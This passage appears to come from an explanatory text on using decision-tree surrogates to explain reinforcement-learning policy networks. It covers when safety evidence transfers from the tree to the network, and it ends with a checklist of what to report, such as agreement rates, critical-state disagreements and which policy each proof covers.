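Evidence that a surrogate is unsafe is easier to apply to the network than evidence that it is safe. If a solver finds a starting state from which the tree fails, researchers can run the network from the same state. The toy Pong network did not fail when tested this way, so the fault was only in the tree. If it had failed, the tree's failure would have helped the researchers find a real fault in the network.

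### When the surrogate replaces the network

If the tree replaces the network, as Rudin would prefer, all of these claims become claims about the tree and are much easier to support. The path to a leaf determines its action in any state, familiar or not. In the two-sensor example, the controller now does depend on sensor A, so the engineer's backup is in the right place. A safety proof for the tree applies to the policy in use, as long as the equations of motion are accurate enough.

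A readable tree can still choose bad actions. A reader can see that a leaf pushes left at 11 degrees without knowing whether the pole will recover, so the tree needs its own tests of return and safety, including under changed conditions. The tree may also handle sensor faults worse than the network did. Suppose the network averages sensors A and B, while the tree reads only A. If A sticks at 2 and B reads −3, the average is −0.5, and the network still pushes left. The tree pushes right, even though it matched the network perfectly while both sensors worked.

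### What to report with a surrogate

Anyone who offers a surrogate as an explanation of a network should report the following:

- The agreement rate of the exact surrogate that readers will see. A score measured before pruning or conversion can hide large losses.
- Agreement on complete new rollouts of the network, leaf by leaf, along with how often the network takes its most common action. This would expose an unreliable leaf behind a good average, as well as a network that matches a one-leaf tree because it always does the same thing.
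- Disagreements in critical states. A surrogate may copy most of a route and miss the one turn that earns the reward.
- The raw returns of both policies, and a comparison of their behaviour from the same starts. This would reveal a tree that balances by chattering, or a formula that hides a weak network's mistakes by outscoring it.
- The region that the fitting data cover, and agreement under specific changes to the environment. Without this, readers may expect a network to finish on a new track because its program does.
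- Any inputs that only the network receives, and how its actions change when someone alters each input. These would catch the missing paddle in Pong and the wrong sensor in cart-pole.
- Which policy each proof covers, and whether the network also fails on the surrogate's counterexamples. Otherwise, readers may credit the network with a guarantee that only the tree has, or blame it for a fault that only the tree has.
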